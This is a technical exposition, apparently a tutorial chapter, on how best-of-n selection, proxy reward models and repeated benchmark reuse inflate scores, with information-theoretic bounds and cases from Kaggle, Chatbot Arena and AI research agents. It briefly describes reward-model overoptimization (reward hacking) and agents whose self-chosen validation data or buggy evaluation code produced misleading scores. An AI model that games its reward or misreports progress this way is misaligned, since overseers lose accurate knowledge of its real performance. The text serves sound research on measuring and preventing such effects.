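The winning score is a poor guide to such gains because it includes the luck. Nakano and colleagues instead tracked progress with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, which scored the answers afresh. For best-of-n, its predictions agreed well with human preferences. They chose n for each model size to make good use of a given amount of computing, which gave 4 samples for the smallest model (760 million parameters), 16 for the middle one (13 billion) and 64 for the largest.

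Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure where the gains end. Because human judgments are too expensive for this, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward.

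With d = √KL, the rise in gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, with α and β depending on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The predictions were accurate.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 2.5 nats (about 32 samples), best-of-n would be no better than a single sample at 10 nats (about 60,000 samples).

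In the normal case, by contrast, m_n is close to 1.3√KL for n between 4 and 1,024, so the real gain is close to 1.3dτ²/√(τ² + σ²), which is a straight line in d with β = 0. Independent normal noise lowers the slope of the line but cannot bend it downwards. Gao and colleagues derived the same split between value and noise and drew the same conclusion. If such noise were the only error, gold reward would always rise with the proxy score, so the fall they observed must have another cause. They attributed it mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

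One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve closely, though. The best of 30,000 answers to this one was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

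KL divergence measures optimization well within one method but not across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same rise in gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

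In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found the same pattern on problems with checkable answers. They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. By the proof above, independent noise could explain the 1.7% accuracy only if a single random answer was right less often than that.

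### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(κs), where s is the output's score and κ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. With κ = 0, all n outputs are equally likely to be picked. As κ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always keeps the top-scoring output.

Soft best-of-n is useful because it approximates the tilted distribution, which is the model's original distribution multiplied by exp(κs) and rescaled. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the original has a higher average score. Sampling from the tilted distribution directly is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most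 sinh²(κ/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With n = 64, this bound is 0.02 nats for κ = 2 but 86 nats for κ = 10, which is too loose to be useful.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-n through the Smoothing Lens*, bounded the divergence of soft best-of-n from the original model. If scores lie between 0 and R, it is at most

log(n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−κR))).

The KL divergence of soft selection from the original distribution never exceeds κR, however large n becomes, which also limits how much luck it can pick up. With κ = 2 and scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 2 nats, whereas ordinary best-of-64 reaches 3.17 nats when no scores tie.

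When true value and noise are both normally distributed, though, softening gains nothing. On average, a fixed share of any rise in score, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is true value, so a softer choice reduces luck and value in the same proportion. Softening can raise the true value only if very high scores go with lower true value, as they did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Aminian and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-n with soft selection by regret, the shortfall in true value from the best possible output. Their upper bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any output. The bound for soft selection depends instead on a weighted average of the errors, plus a term that shrinks as κ grows. When the largest error is much larger than the average, soft selection has the smaller upper bound at some intermediate κ. A smaller upper bound does not prove smaller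 regret, but soft selection also did better in a small experiment. They sampled a 1-billion-parameter language model's answers to prompts from a dataset of safety vulnerabilities, and used another language model's judgments as the true value. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large n, but it fell less with soft selection.

Soft selection has been less useful elsewhere. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions and four settings of κ from 0.5 to 16. The improvement was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

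### Choosing n

If true value rises with n and then falls, there is a best n to find. Khalaf and colleagues gave a condition for it. Let v(u) be the average true value of outputs that score higher than a share u of the model's outputs. The best n satisfies

∫₀¹ v(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative when u is below exp(−1/n) and positive above. For n = 64, this threshold is the 98.4th percentile. Increasing n slightly moves probability from outputs below the threshold to outputs above it, and at the best n the gain in true value exactly offsets the loss. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves for this n using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of samples at random. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution when scores are uniformly distributed.

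Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger gold model. In half of the runs, they corrupted a quarter of the labels. When true value rose and then fell as n increased, tuning either n or κ reached the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, not selecting at all worked best.

They also state, incorrectly, that for any bounded true value the curve either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. Suppose an output is good if its score lies between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then finds a good output 45% of the time with one sample, 75% with 4, under 2% with 100 and 99% with 50,000. Gui and colleagues proved that the curve in n has at most as many turning points as v(u) has. If v(u) has a single peak, a developer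 can safely stop at the first n that brings no improvement.

We can estimate the curve from one set of samples. If we draw N outputs and rank them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N, the output with rank k is the best of a random subset of n with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. Averaging the true values with these probabilities as weights gives an estimate for every n up to N, as OpenAI explains.

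Gui and colleagues turned this into a test. On one half of the data, they measure whether the top-scoring outputs are worse than the average output. If they are, they choose a cap on n and check it on the other half. On public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering four language models and five tasks, true value rarely fell, and only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, it clearly fell in only one case, when a reward model was given the answers without the questions. In that case, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

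*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) modifies best-of-n instead of tuning it. The paper evaluates the method by its win rate, the chance that the selected output beats one from the original model. Ordinary best-of-n can still overoptimize by this standard. The modified version provably avoids this, but it may be too cautious in practice.

No method that estimates the best n from data can account for flaws in outputs too rare to appear in its samples. A flaw confined to the highest-scoring 0.1% of outputs has little effect on best-of-10, which selects one of them about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 selects one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of outputs used to estimate it.

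## Does a small average error rule out a rare large one?

A rule with a small average error can still make very large errors quite often. Suppose a grader scores 100,000 equally good answers with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. An assistant chooses at random between taking the highest-scoring answer, with probability 36%, and taking an answer she named before the marking. Her information usage is 0.36 × log 100,000, or about 4.1 nats (6 bits), about the same as picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers. The average error of the answer she takes is 1.6σ, less than the 2.3σ for the best of 64. But its error exceeds 4σ about 34% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the best of 64.

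Both rules satisfy the upper bound σ√(2I) because it limits only the average error. Someone who must avoid even one very bad choice needs a limit on the probability of a large error.

### The limit that mutual information gives

Let β be the probability of some bad event when the choice is independent of the scores, and p its probability under the actual rule. For an error above 4σ in the chosen score, normal noise gives β = 3.2 in 100,000. Take the two kinds of clerk's record from the proof of the average bound, and reduce each record to a yes or no according to whether the event happened. Throwing away detail cannot increase the KL divergence between the two kinds of record, so

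I ≥ p log(p/β) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − β)).

The right-hand side equals p log(1/β) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − β)) − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a yes or no with probability p. The middle term is never negative and h(p) is at most log 2. Therefore

p ≤ (I + log 2)/log(1/β).

Smith gives the same bound in bits, as (k + 1)/log₂(1/β). For the best of 64, it allows an error above 4σ with probability (4.16 + 0.69)/10.36, or 47%. An earlier version by Russo and Zou, β + √(I/log(1/(2β))), allows 66%. The true probability is 0.2%, but a bound that depends only on I and β can't be lower than 34%, because the assistant's rule has the same I and reaches 34%.

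Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove the corresponding result for trained models. If a model takes at most d bits from M training examples, its error rate on those examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε with probability below

(d + 1)/(2Mε² − 1).

Under the information-based guarantee, a developer needs about ten times as many examples to make a large gap ten times rarer. Under the older theory based on VC dimension, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required confidence. Bassily and colleagues show that the weaker guarantee is unavoidable by constructing a learner that takes a constant number of bits but has a true error of at least ½ with probability at least 1/M, where M is the number of training examples. For example, if the training labels are coin tosses, a learner that memorizes them once in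 M runs and ignores them otherwise takes at most one bit on average, but it fits the noise perfectly when it memorizes them.

### Counting the possible choices

A much stronger limit applies if the number of possible choices is small. Suppose the rule can only ever choose one of 2^k candidates, and each has probability at most β of a large error. The chosen candidate can have a large error only if at least one of the 2^k has one, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Hence

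p ≤ 2^k β.

This is the description-length bound, so called because k bits are enough to describe the choice. It holds even if the errors are correlated. For the best of 64 it gives 64 × 3.2/100,000 = 0.2%, which is almost exactly right when the errors are independent.

The bounds differ just as much for the developer who tries 32 prompts on 400 questions. Bassily and colleagues' formula, with d = 5, gives a probability of at most 86% that the winning prompt's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on new ones by more than 10 percentage points. The description-length bound gives at most 2.1%. With 4,000 questions, the limits are 7.6% and about one in 10³³.

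Scientists face the same problem when they test many hypotheses and report one. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A researcher who picks among 64 tests and wants at most a 5% chance of a false discovery can require a p-value below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. If she knew only that her choice used 6 bits of mutual information, she would need a p-value threshold β with log₂(1/β) ≥ 7/0.05 = 140, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³.

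### Measures that limit every event

The two bounds differ because mutual information is an average. The information in each pairing of a choice with a pattern of noise is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the pair occurs, divided by how often it would occur if choice and noise were independent. In the assistant's rule, 36% of choices have 16.6 bits of information and the rest have none, so the average is 6 bits. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) prove in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that if the average is m bits, the information exceeds k bits with probability at most (m + 0.54)/k. For m = 6 and k = 16.6 this limit is 39%, so the assistant's rule, at 36%, is close to the worst possible.

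Max-information is the largest information in any pairing, rather than the average. If it is k bits, an event with probability β under independence has an actual probability p of at most 2^k β. Rogers and colleagues also use an approximate version, which allows a small extra probability δ and gives p ≤ 2^k β + δ.

Russo and Zou point out that max-information goes up when one candidate is clearly better than the others, even though that candidate usually wins and there is little selection bias. This happens because a win by any other candidate becomes rarer, so it reveals more about the noise. For 1,000 candidates with normal noise, the measures in nats are as follows.

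| Standout candidate wins | Mutual information | Max-information | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time (all equal) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

Maximal leakage, in the last column, avoids the problem. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) defines it, in the notation used here, as

L = log Σ max P(t | e),

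where the sum runs over the possible choices t, and the maximum is over the noise patterns e. The proof that p ≤ β exp(L) is short. The probability that the rule chooses t while t has a large error is at most β times the largest value of P(t | e), and adding these up over t gives the result.

If the noise alone determines the choice, each candidate's maximum probability of being chosen is at most 1, so L is at most log n and the bound is never worse than counting candidates. Randomness in the selection rule lowers L. If the rule picks at random from the 10 best of 1,000 scores, no candidate's probability exceeds 1/10, so the maximum probabilities sum to 100 and large errors become at most 100 times as likely. Soft best-of-n also has small leakage. With scores between 0 and 1, κ = 2 and n = 64, it makes no event more than about 6.7 times as likely, compared with 64 times for ordinary best-of-64.

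A family of measures, Sibson's α-mutual information, connects mutual information (α = 1) to maximal leakage (α = ∞), and its members never decrease as α grows. According to *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019), the member I_α limits the probability of an event to

(β exp(I_α))^((α−1)/α).

For the best of 64 equal candidates, I_α is log 64 for every α, so the bound is 4.5% at α = 2 and falls toward 0.2% as α grows. At α = 1, where I_α is mutual information, the exponent is zero and the bound is 100%, so that case needs the separate argument above. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives the maximal-leakage bound using the same step as that argument, which reduces the problem to whether one event happened.

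### What differential privacy guarantees

Computer scientists first developed differential privacy to protect individuals' records. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing any one record in its data can raise the probability of any set of outputs from p to at most exp(ε)·p + δ. It is purely private if δ = 0.

Soft selection satisfies pure differential privacy. Suppose a developer measures each prompt's accuracy s on 10,000 questions and picks one prompt with probability proportional to exp(50s). A prompt that scores 5 percentage points higher than another is then about 12 times as likely to be picked. Changing the result on one question moves each score by at most 1/10,000, which changes any prompt's probability by at most a factor of exp(0.01), so ε = 0.01.

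Changing all M records one at a time changes the probabilities by at most exp(εM), so a purely private procedure has a max-information of at most εM nats, here 100. Rogers and colleagues cite a far better limit for independent records. Apart from an extra probability δ′, which can be as small as one likes, the max-information is at most

ε²M/2 + ε√(M log(2/δ′)/2).

For the developer, with δ′ set at one in a million, this is 3.2 nats. If a large error has probability 3.2 in 100,000 for a prompt named in advance, it has probability at most 0.08% for the prompt she chooses, even if she compares a million prompts. But her rule is so soft that if one prompt in a million were 5 points better than the rest, she would rarely choose it.

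Rogers and colleagues extend the limit to procedures with δ > 0, which are often more accurate. Their extension requires independent records, because some of these procedures reveal far more when the records depend on one another.

### When large errors are not rare

All these bounds use β, which depends on the tails of the noise. Suppose the error is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted to average zero, so that its standard deviation is also 1. A single error exceeds four standard deviations with probability 0.7%, and the largest of 64 does so 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% for normal noise. The largest of 64 errors averages 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for normal noise, and the largest of 1,024 averages 6.5, compared with 3.2. Russo and Zou's upper bound for exponential tails, cI + σ²/(2c), still applies.

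No such ceiling exists for power-law noise. If the probability of an error e above x is proportional to 1/x³, the average of exp(λe) is infinite for every positive λ, and the proof of the average bound fails. The typical largest error among n candidates then grows as the cube root of n, so it doubles with every three extra bits of selection.

If true values lie in a limited range, heavy-tailed noise makes best-of-n no better than a random pick as n grows. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the expected true value at extremely high scores when true values can also be extreme and the error is independent of them. If value and error are both normally distributed, an extremely high score most likely combines a moderately high value with a moderately large error, because an extreme in either one is very improbable. If both have power-law tails, the score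 most likely comes from a single extreme, in whichever of the two has the heavier tail.

Suppose the probability that the true value exceeds x falls as 1/x⁴, and the probability that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x². A score above 100 is then about 10,000 times as likely to come from the error as from the value. When it does come from the value, the value is around 100, so these rare cases add only 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the average true value. This contribution shrinks as 1/t as the threshold t rises, and the average true value falls back to that of a random output. The post's condition for this is roughly that the value's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Otherwise the rare good cases would still raise the average. If the two tails were swapped, nearly all the extreme scores would come from high true values. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential,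 the average true value rises without limit, provided the values have no upper limit.

The post applies this to a plan in which an AI writes safety research proposals and people rate them. If the raters' errors are heavy-tailed and the quality of proposals is not, choosing the highest-rated proposal is no better than choosing at random. One reader suggested averaging many independent ratings, since averages tend towards a normal distribution. But averaging doesn't remove the far tail of power-law errors, because a single huge error is enough to raise the average. With the 1/x³ tail, the average of ten ratings exceeds a large x about one hundredth as often as a single rating does, but the probability still falls only as 1/x³. The median of five ratings does better, because it exceeds x only if at least three of the five do, and the probability of that falls as 1/x⁹.

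### When the error depends on the value

The post's argument assumes that error and value are independent, but the post expresses doubt that this holds in practice, since more ambitious plans would probably have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate. If error and value are independent, strong selection does no worse than a random pick, as in the proof for best-of-n. If they aren't, the selected output can be worse than random even when the evaluator is right on average about every plan, as in the earlier example of bad answers with noisier scores.

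In that example, the selected answer was at worst an ordinary bad one. If the noise keeps growing as plans get worse, harder selection finds worse and worse plans. Suppose the true value v of a plan is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's noise is normal with standard deviation 1 when v is positive and 1 + |v| when v is negative. The most likely true value of a plan that scores above 10 is then about −2.6, and for a score above 100 it is about −9.5. This happens even though the noise on each plan's score is normal rather than heavy-tailed.

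El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call over-optimization weak when it is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs, using the correlation between the goal and the score as the score rises to distinguish the two. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In its heavy-tailed example, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the distribution of the error depends on the goal. As the score rises, the average goal falls to zero, the lowest value an exponential variable can take. In its light-tailed example, the correlation also vanishes, but the average goal rises without limit. The paper calls this case benign, and it shows that a vanishing correlation does not by itself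 indicate harm.

Dependence can also help. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, as with formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. But a proof checker is useful mainly because it reliably rejects wrong proofs. If good plans were easy to score but the scores of bad ones stayed erratic, the highest scores would go to bad plans, as in the example above.

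## What happens when the same evaluation is used again and again?

So far, each set of scores has been used for only one choice. In practice, a team tests some variants of a model, builds new variants from the best one, and tests those on the same questions. Researchers call this adaptive reuse, because each round depends on earlier results. If the questions happen to suit one variant, the variants built from it keep that lucky advantage, and the next round can add to it.

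Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, each marked right or wrong, and repeating the measurement means drawing 2,500 new questions of the same kind. The noise in a variant's score then has standard deviation σ = ½/√2,500, or 1 percentage point.

### How the bits add up

Let E be the noise in all the scores, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be what the team learns in the first two rounds. By the chain rule for mutual information,

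I(Y₁, Y₂; E) = I(Y₁; E) + I(Y₂; E | Y₁).

The last term is the information the second answer gives about the noise to someone who already knows the first. Each further round adds a term of the same kind. The team bases its final choice on these answers, so by the data-processing inequality its information usage is at most the sum of these terms. Russo and Zou prove this for an analyst who may choose each question in any way, provided she sees the data only through the answers.

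Suppose the team tests 20 variants in each of ten rounds and learns only which variant won each round. Each winner's identity carries at most log 20 = 3.0 nats (4.3 bits), so ten rounds carry at most 30 nats (43 bits). The ceiling on the final winner's inflation is √(2 × 30) = 7.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for a single round and 3.3 for the best of 200 variants that the team wrote before any testing. The ten rounds also involve only 200 variants, but their ceiling is higher because the choice of later variants can depend on earlier results. There are 20¹⁰ possible sequences of winners, about ten trillion, and each could lead to a different final variant.

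The actual inflation depends on how much the variants share. If every round starts afresh, with equally good variants whose noise is independent, the last winner's score is inflated by only 1.9 points on average. Suppose instead that each question has two options, every variant guesses at random, and the variants in each round copy the previous winner's answers except on 250 questions, which they guess again. The best of the 20 variants gets about 15 more of those 250 right than chance, and all later variants keep the gain. If each round covers a different 250 questions, the final variant scores 55.9% on the test but 50% on new questions.

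A team that sees scores as well as names can overfit in fewer rounds. Smith describes an analyst with random data who asks how well each of many yes-or-no features predicts a label, keeps those that are right more than 50% of the time, and has them vote on the label. Every feature is useless, yet with as many features as records, the vote appears to be right 67% of the time by Smith's figures (a normal approximation gives 71%). The analyst adapted only once, but she used one bit of information from every feature. In general, k questions chosen in advance produce errors of order √((log k)/M) on M records, whereas k adaptive questions can produce errors of order √(k/M).

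Russo and Zou suggest setting an information budget in advance and stopping when it runs out. To keep the average inflation below B on M right-or-wrong questions, the budget is 2B²M nats. With 2,500 questions and a limit of 5 points of inflation, the budget is 12.5 nats, enough for four rounds of picking the best of 20. The budget is proportional to the number of questions, so ten times as many questions allow ten times as many rounds.

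### What the remedies cost

Using new questions in each round restores the full budget. With 2,500 new ones per round, every winner's inflation stays below 2.4 points, but ten rounds need 25,000 questions. Dividing the original 2,500 into ten lots of 250 doesn't help, because the noise in each lot is √10 times larger and the ceiling is again 7.7 points. Setting some questions aside and scoring only the final choice on them takes fewer new questions. That score has no selection bias, but it doesn't improve the earlier choices, and the questions no longer give an unbiased score once someone acts on the result.

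Adding random noise to each reported score makes the test reusable for longer. If the noise already in a score is normal with variance σ²/M, and the team sees the score plus independent normal noise of variance ω²/M, the answer carries

½ log(1 + σ²/ω²)

nats. Equal variances give 0.35 nats, or half a bit. In Russo and Zou's protocol, the variance of the added noise grows with the number of answers, and for the j-th answer it is σ²√j/M. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the information after k answers is at most ½(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√k), which is less than √k. The ceiling on inflation is therefore

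σ√(2√k/M),

which grows as the fourth root of k. The proof assumes that the scores are jointly normal, which is roughly true of averages over many questions. For 200 answers on the 2,500 questions, the ceiling is 5.3 points. The price is accuracy, since the last answers contain added noise with a standard deviation of 3.8 points and would often hide a variant that was truly 3 points better.

Smith reports that no method whose answers stay close to both the dataset and the population can improve on fourth-root growth by more than a constant factor. He also describes a method whose error, √(r log k/M), depends mainly on the number of rounds r, so asking many questions at once adds little error if the analyst adapts only a few times.

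Coarse answers limit the information directly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scheme of the same name for machine learning competitions, which changes a participant's displayed score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose that a leaderboard shows the best score so far in steps of 5 points, from 50% to 100%. The display can rise at most ten times, so over k submissions it has at most C(k + 10, 10) possible histories. These carry at most 38 nats of information for 200 submissions and 77 nats for 10,000. On the 2,500 questions, the ceiling after 10,000 submissions is 12.4 points, compared with 55 points for naming the winner in each of 500 rounds of 20 submissions. But a participant who improves from 71% to 74% gets no sign of it. For small datasets, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder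 that leads to severe overfitting.

Blanc showed that nobody needs to design the noise, because random subsamples supply it. Each query sees w randomly drawn records out of M and returns one of r possible answers. All the answers together then carry at most

4 Σ w(r − 1)/M

nats, where the sum runs over the queries. The formula favours tiny queries. A query that marks one random question as right or wrong has w = 1 and r = 2, so on 2,500 questions it reveals at most 0.0016 nats. If the team estimates each variant's accuracy from 100 such votes, 200 variants use 20,000 votes and at most 32 nats, and the ceiling is 8.0 points. Treating the same 100 questions as one query with 101 possible answers would give a limit of 16 nats for a single variant.

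Blanc's method needs a dataset that grows only with the square root of the number of queries, which earlier lower bounds show is optimal. Using fresh batches requires a dataset that grows in proportion to the number of queries, here 20,000 questions for 200 variants. Some procedures, such as stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches), already draw subsamples. The drawback of subsampling is that an estimate from 100 votes has a standard error of 5 points.

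The table compares the options for 200 variants in ten rounds.

| What the team sees | Information, at most | Ceiling on inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every exact score | 928 nats | 43 points | None |
| The name of each round's winner | 30 nats | 7.7 points | No scores |
| Scores with added noise | 14 nats | 5.3 points | Added noise of up to 3.8 points |
| Scores from 100 random votes | 32 nats | 8.0 points | Standard error of 5 points |
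| Each round's winner on new questions | 3 nats per round | 2.4 points | 25,000 questions |

The 43-point ceiling for exact scores is far above what most teams would suffer, because it allows for a team that deliberately exploits the test. Ordinary developers extract much less information from the scores.

### Kaggle and other competitions

Kaggle's machine learning competitions, which have run since 2010, offer a natural experiment. Throughout a competition, participants submit predictions and see their scores for one part of the hidden test data on a public leaderboard. The final ranking comes from a private leaderboard, which uses another part of the data and stays hidden until the end. The difference between a participant's two scores measures how far they have fitted the public part.

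In a Kaggle competition on particle physics data, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) traces the fall to the team's own tactics, which included adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score. That score had a sharp peak that did not appear on the private data. If 2,000 equally good teams had each submitted once, luck would have raised the leader's score by at most 3.9σ on average. The top ten scores were close together, so much less luck could account for a fall of seven places.

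*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots public and private scores over time for the competitions where they differed most, so it shows that large gaps happen but not how common they are. A 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This fits the arithmetic for large test sets. With 10,000 public examples, σ is at most half a point, and the best of 1,000 submissions fixed in advance is inflated by at most 1.9 points on average.

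Small test sets give less protection. The ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and its organizers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With 100 tasks, σ can be as high as 5 points, so the ceiling for the best of 10,000 submissions fixed in advance is 21 points. If participants adapted to the scores, even one bit per score would make the bound useless.

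### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user sends a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena.

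To measure the effect of luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The reported intervals were about 21 points either side, which implies σ of about 10.7 if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, and the upper bound on that average is 27 points.

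Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 variants according to their text, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this simulation drew scores from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a boost of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes.

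The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. On the Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants is then inflated by about 14 points on average and by at most 18. This is close to LMArena's figure, and ties between answers would bring the two closer. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a spread of about 27 points, far more than the votes alone would produce, so the rest must come from real differences between the variants. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this criticism and argues that helping developers find a better variant is part of a benchmark's job.

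New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If luck inflates a score by 11 points after 3,000 votes, then 7,000 more votes reduce the inflation to about 3 points, even if the old votes still count. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

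If a model scores well because it suits the Arena's voters better than other users, new votes will not remove that advantage. In another test, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all luck, but the votes are not enough to tell whether the higher-scoring version is better in general. The researchers also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resemble the Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Such a gain persists with new voters, and it is part of b wherever the Arena's standard differs from the one that matters. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over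 to the Arena.

### AI agents that work against a fixed score

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of proposing a change, testing it and building on the result. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) includes notes from one agent that was training a language model to follow instructions better. The original model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. A trained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, but every trained version scored lower than the original on the full test. The apparent gain of 0.047 was smaller than the sample's standard error of 0.07. The agent ran 15 experiments. If it had compared 15 equally good versions on samples of this size, the highest score would have been 0.12 too high on average, and the upper bound on that average is 0.16.

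*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluation procedure matters over longer searches. Its agents worked on 30 past Kaggle competitions for 72 hours with eight graphics processors. The full system used a fixed split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agents saw the candidates' scores but not the labels used to compute them. The final result came from a separate held-out test set. In the comparison system, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores.

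| Average percentile on the human leaderboards | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents evaluate themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The gains calculated from the table are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame inconsistent measurement instead, because an agent that keeps changing its validation data will sometimes get an easy split, mistake the high score for progress and build on it. Some of the errors were not due to luck. In one case, a bug in an agent's evaluation code gave perfect scores whatever the data, so no amount of new data would have exposed it.

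If an agent were overfitting the fixed search data, choosing the final candidate by its score on that data should work worse than choosing it by its score on the unused 10%. The difference was marginal, and results on the test set kept improving either way. Under the theory, reuse could still have affected the scores. Eight processors that each tested 20 candidates a day would test 480 in three days. For a task scored by accuracy on 1,000 hidden examples, the ceiling on the expected inflation of the best score is 5.6 points if the 480 candidates are fixed in advance, and adaptive search raises it. This inflation does little harm if it is similar for all the leading candidates. The experiment shows that the agents' choices remained good, but the researchers warn that overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

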